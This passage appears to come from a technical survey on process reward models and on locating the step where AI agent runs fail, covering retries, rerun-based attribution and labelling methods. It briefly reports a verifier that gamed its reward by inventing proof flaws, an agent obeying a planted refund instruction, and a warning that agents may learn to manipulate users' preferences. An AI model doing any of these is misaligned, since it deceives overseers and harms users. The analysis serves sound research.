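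*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers another explanation for DeepSeek's choice, that step rewards would have kept the model from learning to correct itself. This is plausible, since a model has to make mistakes to practise fixing them, but DeepSeek did not report an experiment that tests it.

DeepSeek has since returned to learned judges for proofs, which have no final number to check. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier that lists the problems in a proof and then scores the whole proof 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, the verifier could earn full reward by giving the right score while inventing the problems. The team added a second model to check whether the listed problems were real, which raised the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of its scores did not change, so an accurate overall score is poor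 evidence that a judge has found the actual mistake.

The resulting system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition. It selected proofs by their whole-proof scores and revised them using written lists of their flaws, so even this success relied partly on identifying specific errors.

### Several attempts instead of a diagnosis

If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and its runs are independent, the probability that at least one of *N* runs succeeds is

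1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each run succeeds independently with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 0.51 in two runs, 0.76 in four, and 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 0.94, in eight. An agent that usually fails can therefore almost always produce at least one good run in eight, and nobody has to find out why the others failed.

Only a perfect selector achieves 0.94. Picking a run at random gives 0.3, the same as running the agent once. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of good runs and 20% of bad ones, and the system picks at random among the accepted runs. An accepted run is then good with probability 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14) = 0.66, and the system succeeds about 65% of the time with eight runs. More runs would barely help, because success can't exceed 66%. If the verifier accepted only 5% of bad runs, success with eight runs would rise to about 84%.

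Success rates also vary between tasks. If the agent solves half of its tasks with probability 0.6 and can never solve the other half, its average is still 0.3, but picking the best of eight runs with a perfect selector succeeds only 50% of the time. DeepSeek's results on AIME 2024 show this effect. A single attempt by R1 was right 79.8% of the time. If every problem were equally hard, two attempts would include a right answer 96% of the time, but 64 attempts included one only 90.0% of the time. Majority voting was right 86.7% of the time, about two thirds of the gain that a perfect selector would give. Agents often can't use voting, because their runs end in a changed database or edited files, with no single answer to count.

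A whole-run score can also help a system decide when to give up. When Uesato and colleagues let their system decline the 30% of problems on which its chosen solution scored lowest, its final-answer error fell from 14.1% to 2.7%. An AI customer service agent could pass its low-scoring cases to a person.

### Limits and replies

The main limit of scoring only the whole run is that the score doesn't show where the error occurred. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) explains that a learner with only final results has to infer which steps were correct by comparing results across runs. One failed roaming run therefore isn't enough for the system to steer the next attempt away from line B.

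Supporters of scoring only the whole run can reply that a fresh attempt may pick the right line by chance, and that many failures have no single decisive error to find. Retrying works when mistakes are random, but an agent that misreads the account the same way every time will fail all eight attempts.

Every attempt also requires a full run. If a check is available after each run, the system can stop at the first success, which reduces the average from eight runs to about 3.1 when p = 0.3. Attempts can also run in parallel to save time. But long tasks can need many more attempts. If each step goes right with probability 0.99 and any mistake makes the run fail, a 200-step run succeeds 13% of the time. Reaching the same 0.94 probability of at least one success would then take about 20 runs, or 4,000 steps.

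The most serious limit is side effects. Eight attempts on a live account could enable roaming on both lines and make the customer restart the phone repeatedly. The usual solution is to run all the attempts on copies and apply only the best one. This works for software repair, where files are easy to copy, and for benchmarks with a simulated customer. It doesn't work with a real customer, or with any action whose effect the agent has to observe before it can continue.

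Scoring only results can also reward unwanted side effects. Uesato and colleagues warn that an agent trained on users' overall satisfaction may learn to influence what users want or report instead of serving them better. Feedback on each action reduces this incentive because later changes in the user's opinion don't alter the reward for earlier actions.

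## The case for finding the error by re-running the agent

Supporters of the third view object that a step score is only a judgment about a transcript. They argue that locating an error requires an experiment, in which one changes a suspect step or lets the agent choose again, then reruns the rest.

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives an example of how a transcript can mislead. A customer's message contains a planted instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The refund call does the damage, but it only carries out a decision made one step earlier, so a developer who fixes the call leaves the cause in place.

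### Three definitions of the error

Zhang and colleagues, who built the Who&When dataset, define the decisive error through a correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the run with the mistaken action at step *t* replaced by a correct one. The decisive error is at step

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0 }.

In the roaming run, this is step 4, because enabling roaming on line A would have got the data working and the first three steps contain no mistakes.

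The definition describes an experiment, but three experts labeled the dataset by reading the runs. They spent about 84 hours on 184 failures, judging which correction would have worked, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The definition also depends on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions become correct too. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) instead has the same agents continue from the corrected step. If a run contains two fatal mistakes, the agents may still make the second after the first is corrected, and the run then still fails.

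Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the point at which failure becomes inevitable. If C(t) is the set of feasible continuations after step *t*, and Ω is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the failure step is

t* = min { t : Ω(prefix t + c) = 0 for every c in C(t) }.

In the roaming run, this is step 10, when the agent closes the case. Until then, it could still enable roaming on line A, even after step 4 and the customer's complaint at step 9. Chen and colleagues apply the same principle to teams of agents. If one agent invents a fact and the agent responsible for checking it fails to do so, they blame the missed check, because the team could still have recovered until then. That is reasonable for assigning responsibility, but step 10 is far too late to start a retry. Also, no finite number of reruns can prove that every continuation fails.

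Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, replace "inevitable" with a probability. The prefix value after step *t* is

V(hₜ) = P(Y = 1 | hₜ, π, B − t),

where hₜ is the prefix, π is the agent, B is the limit on steps and Y = 1 means success. The drop at step *t* is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). On a failed run, the drops add up to V(h₀), the agent's success rate on the task, so each step has a share of the loss.

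Suppose the agent solves the roaming task 60% of the time, and its chance is still 0.60 after step 3. The remaining values, also invented, might be these:

| After step | Prefix value | Drop | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 17% |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3% |
| 9 | 0.12 | −0.06 | −10% |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 20% |

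The value rises at step 9 because the complaint gives the agent a reason to look again. Shen and colleagues call the step with the largest drop in value the decisive step, and here that is step 4. Their point of no return is the earliest step from which the value stays at or below 0.15, with 95% confidence at each measured point. With the exact values above, the point of no return is step 5, when the agent tells the customer that roaming is on.

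### Replacing a step or sampling it again

An experimenter can replace a step with a better action or let the agent choose again. *CausalFlow* (2026) takes the first approach, looking for small replacements that turn a failure into a success. Letting the agent choose again doesn't require knowing the right action, but it can miss a mistake that the agent always makes. If the agent picks line B every time, the prefix value is already near zero before step 4, so it doesn't drop there. Replacing the action would still expose the mistake.

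Resampling a step also changes everything after it. In the example, restarting at step 1 succeeds 60% of the time, although step 1 is only a greeting, because the agent gets a new chance at step 4. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which resampling has a statistically detectable effect. With few reruns, that would probably be step 4. With enough reruns, it would be step 10, because the agent still has a 12% chance of success just before that step. Comparing neighbouring prefixes keeps the chosen step from moving later as the number of reruns grows.

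Some failures need two mistakes. In one of Shah's synthetic tests, the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time when sampled again. Resampling both lowers the failure probability from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Tested separately, the first step gets credit for 0.91, because the second step changes with it, and the second gets credit for 0.70. Together they get far more than the total. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages a step's contribution with and without the other mistake in place:

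½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455.

Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45. The evidence for the method comes only from synthetic cases like this one, where the right answer is known in advance.

A test that replaces an action needs a control, because the agent might have succeeded on a second try anyway. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) subtracts the success rate after replaying the agent's original action from the success rate after replacing it. In a simulated back office for an online shop, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time when its original action was replayed at a random step. Without the control, all of those recoveries would have counted as correct diagnoses.

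### What the rollouts cost

The simplest way to estimate a prefix value is to run *n* rollouts from the prefix and count the successes. The standard error is

√(V(1 − V) / n).

Ten rollouts from each step of a 40-step run require 400 partial runs, which equal roughly 200 full runs because each covers about half of the task on average. When the true success rate V is 0.5, the standard error is 0.16 for each estimate and 0.22 for the difference between two neighbouring estimates. If V stayed at 0.5 throughout the run, chance alone would produce about two apparent drops of 0.4 or more. Reducing the standard error of each difference to 0.1 would take 50 rollouts per step, or 2,000 partial runs.

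Binary search needs far fewer rollouts than testing every step. It re-runs the agent from the middle of the run, then searches the later half if the agent still usually succeeds and the earlier half if it doesn't. Six tests are enough for a 40-step run, which makes 60 rollouts at ten per test. But this assumes that the chance of success falls only once. If it declines gradually, the search returns the step where it crosses the chosen threshold, which may not contain an important mistake.

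A single noisy test can also send the search in the wrong direction. Suppose a prefix passes if at least four of ten rollouts succeed. A prefix with a value of 0.6 would fail 5% of the time, and one with a value of 0.2 would pass 12% of the time.

These costs make rollouts more suitable for research, or for producing training labels for a PRM, than for diagnosing every failed run.

### The prefix-value study

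Shen and colleagues used this method to test whether "first mistake" labels mark the place where an agent loses its chance of success. Their 150 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues with automatic tests. The main agent used the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B, with a limit of 100 steps. It attempted each task eight times and succeeded in 68% of the runs. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. Shen and colleagues took the failed runs for their test from those tasks, because an agent that almost always fails a task has little chance of success to lose.

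To restore a run, the team repeated its commands in a fresh container and checked that the outputs and files matched the original. This worked for 70 of 94 runs. The others printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens.

The team then measured 47 failed runs as follows:

1. Run eight rollouts from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, from every tenth step after that, and from just before the end.
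2. Where neighbouring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test points between them to narrow down the drop.
3. Increase the sample to 32 rollouts on each side of the largest drop found.
4. Use 24 rollouts at a time to find the point of no return.
5. Run at least 16 rollouts on each side of every step that a judge labelled as the first mistake.

This took 331 rollouts per run on average, including 55 to check the labels.

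Four OpenAI models judged the runs using Rahman and colleagues' prompt for finding the earliest error. The judges also received ten successful runs, with the outcomes withheld. GPT-5.5 and o3, the most similar pair from different model generations, gave the same answer for 21 of the 57 runs. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra agreed on 52, but both also reported a mistake in eight of the ten successful runs. A human annotator labelled 30 of the failed runs.

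The table shows where the labels fell relative to the largest drop.

| Who labelled | Before the drop | At the drop | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | "No mistake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Human (30 runs) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

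Only 7 of the four models' 188 answers named the step where the estimated chance of success dropped the most. At 66% of the steps the models labelled, that chance did not fall.

In one run, for example, the agent was fixing a spacing bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. Nine of 32 rollouts started after step 5 succeeded, but none of the 32 started after step 6 did. Step 6 was a harmless file search, but the agent had just settled on the wrong part of the code as the source of the bug. Three judges chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a passing test run.

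Most runs had no sharp drop like this one. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single drop accounted for half of the total decline. The largest drop usually came early, about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 runs it came at or before the agent's first edit.

Shen and colleagues also tested having the agent abandon the run and start again with its remaining steps. They chose the first step at which starting over had a chance of success at least 0.10 higher than continuing. They estimated that restarting there would raise the average success rate on the affected tasks from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting at the step a judge labeled would lower it by 0.03 to 0.08. In 240 actual restarts from the measured steps, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing.

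The comparison with the judges favors the measured rule, because it assumes that the rule never interrupts a run that would have succeeded but counts the judges' false alarms against them. On failed runs alone, restarting at either GPT-6 judge's label gave an expected success rate of 0.32, slightly better than the 0.29 for the measured restart point. The main problem with these two judges was that they also flagged successful runs.

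### What this means for models trained on first-mistake labels

The study suggests that a PRM trained on first-mistake labels may learn where a transcript looks wrong rather than where the agent lost its chance of success. If so, a PRM that agrees better with the labels would not necessarily find better restart points. Of the nine methods the team ranked, the small model GPT-6 Luna agreed best with the other judges' labels but came fourth by how much of the lost value fell within one step of its answer. However, the team tested prompted models and one human, not a trained PRM such as Rahman and colleagues' Scout.

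Sampling noise weakens the most striking result, the seven out of 188. When Shen and colleagues simulated repeats of the full procedure, they recovered the same largest drop in only 28% of cases and came within three steps of it in 47%, so even a perfect judge would often disagree with the measured location. Seven out of 188 is still very low, but the two GPT-6 judges came within three steps of the largest drop in 32% of runs, which is much closer to the method's own 47%.

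The 66% is also hard to interpret, because 16 rollouts on each side of a labelled mistake can miss a small drop in value, and the value can barely drop further once the run is almost certain to fail. The small number of large drops is stronger evidence. Only 9 of the 162 labelled mistakes had an estimated drop of at least 0.2, although a true drop of 0.3 would usually produce an estimate that large.

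In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents often recovered from their mistakes. A mistake that the agent reliably repairs doesn't lower the prefix value, so a step labeled as an error can be a real mistake but a poor place to restart. Repaired mistakes may also explain some of the errors reported in successful runs, although the prompt asked only for errors that contribute to failure.

The study also leaves out tasks that the agent nearly always fails, where a repeated mistake would be most visible to an outside judge. Canale and Soulis studied such failures and got results more favourable to judges. They kept 62 runs whose failures the agent tended to repeat, and asked 13 models to choose a step and a replacement action. Pairs of models chose the same step 62% of the time on average. Replacements at the step most often chosen by the other models raised the success rate by 48.1 percentage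 points over the control, compared with 30.5 points at other steps. A judge can therefore find useful repairs by reading a transcript, at least when it knows that the run failed and must propose a fix. The evidence comes from one simulated environment, and a single small model produced 41 of the 62 failures.

Shen and colleagues repeated their study with a weaker agent, Qwen3.5-9B, and found a similar pattern. The steps the judges chose showed no drop 63% of the time, and the judges picked the step with the largest drop in 14 of 240 answers. But 58% of this agent's rollouts ran out of steps, so the curves partly reflect the step limit. Both agents also come from the same model family and use the same software, so it is too early to apply the percentages to customer service or web browsing.

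### When several locations are valid

Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that many failures have no single correct location. One analyst may expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts an attempt to write code, so they blame different steps. In 289 runs, three experts independently marked every step they thought contributed to failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%.

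The team therefore ranks steps by how many experts chose them and compares this ranking with a model's. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 after three attempts per run, while a random ranking scored 0.13. In and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that accept only one answer make models look worse at finding errors than they are.

A step that only one expert marked could be that expert's mistake, so disagreement alone doesn't prove that every answer is valid. Reruns can help separate these cases, and they give some support to the claim that more than one answer can be valid. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either making the agent read the policy at step 5 or issuing the right refund at step 40 can repair the run. The later repair keeps more of the existing work, while the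 earlier one relies on the agent to use the policy correctly.

This also affects how to score methods that use reruns. When Chen and colleagues let a diagnostic agent rerun parts of a failed run, it found the labelled step in 33.3% of cases, compared with 30.3% when it could only read the record. Experts had labelled one step for each failure, so choosing another step would have counted as wrong even if a repair there worked.

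In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 failed runs from the Who&When dataset and judged the error labels uncertain in 14, often because the agents had tried several plans and each had failed for its own reason. DoVer instead measures whether a repair works. It splits a run wherever the agents make a new plan. For each part, a language model proposes a faulty step and edits the plan or an instruction at that point. DoVer then keeps the earlier steps and reruns the rest three times.

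DoVer's reruns succeeded 17.6% of the time on two sets of harder research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set and 49.0% on school mathematics. On one of the harder sets, two methods that revised the work only after the run had ended fixed none of the 26 failures. Neither method reran the agents from the same step without an edit, so some of DoVer's successes could be due to luck.

DoVer counts a diagnosis as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed, and as refuted if the agents follow the edit but make little progress. In one refuted case, the edit was an instruction to open a file the agent had already opened. A diagnosis with the correct location could also be refuted because the edit was badly chosen. On the harder tasks, 58% to 67% of the tests were inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the edit. One agent had to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no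 tool to do it. After Ma and colleagues added that tool and improved how the agents handled PDF files, DoVer solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

All of these reruns work only if someone can restore the original run. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tests a suspected cause on new tasks. For the roaming run, it might create other accounts with two lines and check whether the agent picks the wrong line again. It attributes an error to the agent's general behaviour if there are at least three such tasks and the error recurs in at least two thirds of them. This can reveal a habit that needs fixing, but it can't establish which step made the original run fail.

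## Step labels from people, model judges and planted errors

Training or testing a PRM requires runs with labeled steps. People or a strong language model can read each run and label its steps. Researchers can also plant an error in a run, so that they already know where it is.

### Labels from people

For AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues recruited annotators with at least a computer science degree and a year's experience with language models. They had to complete a tutorial and pass a test before they started. The annotators labelled 8,509 agent steps in all. The table describes the benchmark's three labels in more detail, with examples from the roaming task.

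| Label | What earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | A correct step that clearly advances the task, including one that finds and fixes an earlier mistake | Looking up the account |
| 0 | A reasonable step with little or unclear effect, such as a call that fails for outside reasons | A lookup that times out |
| −1 | A wrong or harmful step, such as misreading a result, inventing evidence or breaking a policy | Enabling roaming on line B |

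Two people labelled every run independently and then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most steps in many runs have the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The reported kappa is 0.767, so the annotators achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement over chance. This kappa implies a chance agreement of about 53%.

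Like step accuracy, the 89.1% can hide disagreement about the first error, so it probably overstates how well people agree on where to restart.

In pilot studies, people labelled complicated tool-using runs inconsistently, so Fan and colleagues gave the annotators official solutions and labels proposed by three language models. Seeing the proposed labels could sway the annotators' own judgements, an effect called anchoring. The final labels matched those of the three models on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, so the annotators did not simply copy them. As a further check, a separate group relabelled 100 runs without the models' suggestions and matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps.

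Fan and colleagues conclude that the suggestions mainly made the work easier. That is plausible, but the drop from 89.1% to 84.06% could also mean that two people who saw the same suggestions agreed partly because of them. The lower figure is the safer estimate of how well independent readers agree.

Zhang and colleagues needed about 27 minutes of expert time per failure to label the Who&When dataset, though they recorded only the responsible agent, the step of the decisive error and a short reason. Some runs have as many as 130 steps. If an agent had searched the web, the experts had to visit the same pages to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it.

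The three experts first divided the failures among themselves. They discussed the cases they had marked as uncertain until they all agreed, without taking a majority vote, and then checked one another's work. Only one expert initially labelled each failure, so there is no independent agreement rate for the labels they felt sure of to compare with the 89.1%.

The main difficulty for Zhang and colleagues was picking, from several mistakes in the same run, the one serious enough to cause the failure. They acknowledge that this choice can be subjective. The labels also contained simple errors. When Feng, Sui and colleagues later used the dataset, they had to remove cases in which the labelled step came after the end of the run.

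### Why agents need a neutral label

A mathematics problem normally contains everything needed to solve it, but an agent often has to discover how its environment works. An agent analysing a data file might guess the name of a column, get an error message and then look up the real name. The guess failed, but it was a reasonable way to learn about the file. With only two labels, an annotator would have to either mark a failed step as good or mark useful exploration as bad.

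*Rewarding the Scientific Process* found that three existing PRMs, built mainly for reasoning problems, often gave low scores to steps where an agent had made this type of wrong guess but still reached the right final answer. A system that used these scores to decide which attempts to continue would have dropped some that were going to succeed.

Fan and colleagues instruct model judges to treat a first failure as neutral if it had an outside cause, but usually to give −1 when the agent repeats the same action without a meaningful change. The judges can also treat a false statement as neutral if nothing later relies on it.

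Neutral steps make up 4% to 10% of steps in failed runs and 3% to 7% in successful ones, depending on the source of the tasks. They are hard to label because the value of a search often becomes clear only when the agent uses what it found, yet the same instructions tell the judge to consider only what was known at the time. When the goal is to find the first error, confusing 0 with +1 does no harm, but confusing 0 with −1 can move the predicted error to a harmless step.

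### Steps after the first error

Some labelling schemes assume that everything after the first error is wrong. Suppose that at step 6 of the roaming run, the agent notices its mistake, turns roaming off on line B and enables it on line A. These schemes would still label step 6 and all later steps as errors, even though the customer now has working data. Fan and colleagues' carry-forward rule gives −1 to step 5, which depends on the mistake, but +1 to step 6, which corrects it.

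In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in mathematics, using models that write long solutions and often revise their own reasoning. Their two labelling rules closely resemble the carry-forward rule. A step that builds on a mistake is also wrong ("error propagation"), but a step that corrects the mistake or starts a new, sound approach is right ("error cessation").

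They first tested existing PRMs on two sets of solutions, all with correct final answers. One set contained no wrong steps, while the other contained mistakes that the model later corrected. The table shows how often each PRM accepted the solutions as correct.

| PRM | No mistakes | Corrected mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 93% | 59% |
| MathShepherd-PRM-7B | 79% | 27% |

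Two of these PRMs reject a large share of solutions that recovered from a wrong step. This is a problem, although a low score for the step itself would be reasonable.

Yang and colleagues then trained PRMs on the same solutions with and without the labels after the first error. Each PRM picked one of 64 solutions to each problem. On 500 competition problems, the PRM trained on all the labels picked a correct solution 79.2% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the one trained only on labels up to the first error. When the second PRM was trained on extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, it also reached 79.2%. On a harder set, the PRM trained on all the labels still did better, 23.3% to 16.7%, but that set has only 30 problems, so the difference is two problems. The later labels seem useful mainly because they provide more training data per solution.

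Fan and colleagues tested the carry-forward rule on agents by asking models to label eight attempts at each task from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and using the labels to help choose one attempt. Without the rule, the success rate fell from 64.2% to 50.9% with one model as judge and from 58.5% to 52.8% with another, but rose from 49.1% to 52.8% with a third. These percentages fit a test of 53 questions, so the last two changes amount to three questions and two questions, respectively. The rule probably helps a judge that can follow the consequences of an error, but the test is too small to confirm this.

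The choice of rule also affects retries. Jia and colleagues' prefix labels, under which a faulty prefix stays faulty, are well suited to finding the first error. But if an agent repairs a mistake at step 4 and then makes a fatal one at step 12, the first error is a poor place to restart. Carry-forward labels would show that the run had recovered before step 12.

### Labels from model judges

A language model can label far more steps than a team of experts. Yang and colleagues used OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to help produce 1.7 million training examples, and wrote the two rules into its prompt. They also had people check labels from several models, and the checkers accepted 96.3% of o1's, 72.6% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 66.8% of GPT-4o's.

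The quality of the labels therefore depends heavily on the judge. The check was strict in requiring both the label and the explanation to be reasonable. But the checkers read the model's explanation before deciding, so a persuasive one could have influenced them. They also had the correct final answer, and mathematics is easier to check than an agent's work.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* describes a way to get more out of a small amount of human checking. The team built DataPRM, a PRM for agents that analyse data, in the following way:

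1. A model attempted each task four times. The team kept the attempts only if their final answers were not all the same, because such cases show the PRM more of the difference between good and bad work.
2. A model made a first set of step labels and explained the errors. The team then used an existing method to merge similar errors into categories.
3. Human experts checked the explanations for the merged categories, which then became examples in the judge's prompt.
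4. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, assigned the final labels.

This produced more than 7,000 training examples. The experts mostly checked types of error, which takes far less time than labelling every step.

DataPRM's labels separate mistakes by whether the agent can recover from them. A correct step gets 1. A correctable mistake, such as a syntax error or a wrong file path, gets 0.5 if it triggers feedback that could help the agent fix it. A mistake that leads to a dead end gets 0. The 0.5 label is for steps that are wrong, whereas Fan and colleagues' neutral label is for steps that were reasonable to take.

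The team checked 100 labels by hand and agreed with 86.0% of them. With so few checks, the true agreement rate could be about seven percentage points higher or lower. The weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement between 0 and 1 four times as heavily as one between neighbouring labels, was 0.83.

The extra label improved the finished PRM slightly. When the PRM chose among 16 attempts on a data-analysis benchmark, the agent's accuracy was 40.9% with all three labels and 39.8% without the middle one. Removing doubtful training examples did not help. Three filters gave accuracies between 39.3% and 40.0%, perhaps because they also removed unusual but useful examples. Some label noise may therefore be tolerable when the PRM only has to rank attempts, but finding the exact step requires more accurate labels.

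The weakness of this scheme is that the judge predicts an error is "irrecoverable" without letting the agent try to recover, whereas the rollouts in the previous section measured the chance of recovery directly. The judge may therefore give zero scores to errors that an agent could fix. In *AdaPRA* (2026), a study of data-science agents, the team ran DataPRM on agents as they worked, and most of the zero scores were for errors such as scripts that failed to run, references to missing files or code that did not match the plan. The first two closely resemble DataPRM's own examples of correctable mistakes. However, the team had to make five changes to run DataPRM live, and the agents were training machine-learning models, a kind of task that DataPRM's developers had left for future work.

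Model judges also tend to call too many steps correct, as even the best models did in Fan and colleagues' tests. If a judge accepts a misleading success message once, it will probably do so in similar runs too, and a PRM trained on its labels can learn to make the same mistake. Adding more labels from the same judge would not fix that, whereas a second human annotator might notice what the first one missed.

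### Planting an error

Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, plant errors in successful runs by teams of agents. They record each successful run with the models' randomness turned off as far as possible. They then choose one or more agents and the types of error to plant, using 14 types that other researchers drew from more than 150 natural failures. A language model either changes what the chosen agent reads or replaces its output with a faulty version that suits the task, such as code with an infinite loop. If the new run fails, they keep it and use the planted errors as its labels.

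The method could replace line A with line B at step 4 of a successful version of the roaming run, so nobody would have to search for the mistake.

The resulting dataset contains 9,533 failed runs. Labelling that many at the rate of the Who&When experts would take about 4,400 hours. Depending on how the agents were organised, 34.1% to 76.5% of attempts caused a failure, so each usable run took 1.3 to 2.9 attempts on average.

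Three experts classified the main error in 100 runs without seeing the planted labels. They agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85 and with the planted labels at 0.81, so the planted errors are mostly the type they were meant to be.

These labels name the faulty agents and the types of error, but not the step. Each run contains about 2.6 planted errors on average, and the failure alone doesn't show which one caused it. AgenTracer, another project, plants errors at selected steps, so the decisive step is known from the start, according to *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026).

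In *Conformal Agent Error Attribution*, Feng, Sui and colleagues (2026) adapted Kong and colleagues' method to produce step labels. They picked a random step in a run, restarted the agents from there and added an instruction to make a particular type of error. If the run then failed, they labelled that step the decisive error. This produced 4,800 failed runs on mathematics problems. They used 4,000 to train and tune a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to score how likely each step is to be the decisive error, and kept the other 800 for calibration and testing.

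| Scorer | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.118 | 0.500 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a simple prompt | 0.110 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4o-mini with several roles | 0.164 | 0.554 |
| Qwen3-1.7B trained on planted errors | 0.731 | 0.762 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen error step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other step. By this measure, the small trained model is clearly better than the prompted ones, which hardly beat guessing.

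The accuracy figures need more caution because they may not measure how often a model finds the right step. Before training, the same Qwen model had an accuracy of 0.509, but its AUROC of 0.505 was no better than chance. The runs average about 8.5 steps, so picking a step at random would be right about 12% of the time. The 0.509 would make more sense if it were the share of individual steps classified correctly as "error" or "no error". If the 0.731 is also that kind of accuracy, it isn't comparable with the 0.110, and a model that always answered "no error" would score higher, at about 0.88. Under a simple model with bell-shaped scores, an AUROC of 0.762 corresponds to finding the right step about 37% of the time, which is three times as good as guessing but far below 73%.

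### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Planted errors differ from natural ones in several ways. An agent told to make a mistake may write differently from one that believes it is right, and a PRM could learn to recognise that difference in style. Feng and colleagues initially spread their planted errors evenly through the runs, while the labelled errors in Who&When tend to come early. Both teams also discarded runs in which the agents recovered from the planted error, so a PRM trained on the remaining runs would see only mistakes that ended in failure.

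Kong and colleagues compared runs containing planted mistakes with two collections of natural failures by converting the text of each run into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average planted run was 0.521 from the average of one natural collection and 0.398 from the average of the other, while the two natural averages were 0.490 apart. This shows that the planted and natural runs are broadly similar in content, but one planted mistake changes only a small part of a long run, so the comparison doesn't show that the mistakes themselves look natural.

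Training a model on planted errors and testing it on natural ones is a better check. Kong and colleagues did this with Who&When, asking models to name the faulty agent. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, before and after training.

| Model | Training method | Planted errors | Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Imitating the labels | 35.8 → 76.5 | 49.9 → 51.1 |
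| Qwen2.5-14B | Reinforcement learning | 35.8 → 49.7 | 49.9 → 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Imitating the labels | 27.6 → 60.0 | 40.9 → 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning | 27.6 → 35.4 | 40.9 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Imitating the labels | 21.3 → 64.8 | 27.8 → 45.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Reinforcement learning | 21.3 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 50.9 |

Imitation always produced a larger gain than reinforcement learning on planted errors and a smaller one on natural errors. It raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score by 41 points on planted errors but by only one point on Who&When. Beyond two passes through the training data, imitation continued to improve results on planted errors but worsened those on Who&When. Kong and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning the style of the artificial data.

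The number of faulty agents may also explain part of the gap. In one of the agent systems, Kong and colleagues planted errors in an average of 3.6 out of four agents. A model that flagged all four every time would have an F1 of about 95 on those runs, but it would score lower on Who&When, where only one agent is labelled as responsible.

Still, the smaller models improved considerably on natural failures. After reinforcement learning, they came close to much larger models without this training, such as OpenAI's o3 at 53.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 55.6. Training on planted errors can therefore help a model identify which agent is at fault. It is less clear whether it also helps a model find the faulty step in a natural failure, because Kong and colleagues tested only how well models identified agents and error types, and Feng and colleagues did not report results for their trained scorer on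 Who&When.

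## Step labels worked out from final outcomes

Labeling steps with experts, model judges or planted errors takes extra work, while a check on the final result is often already available. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to work out a label for each step from the single result of that check.

### Labels from rollouts

The best-known method comes from mathematics. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. To label a step, they have a language model continue the solution from there N times. If *c* of the N continuations reach the right answer, the step can get either of two labels:

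hard label = 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0

soft label = c / N

If two of eight continuations succeed, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.25. The soft label estimates the prefix value, while the hard label shows only whether any continuation succeeded.

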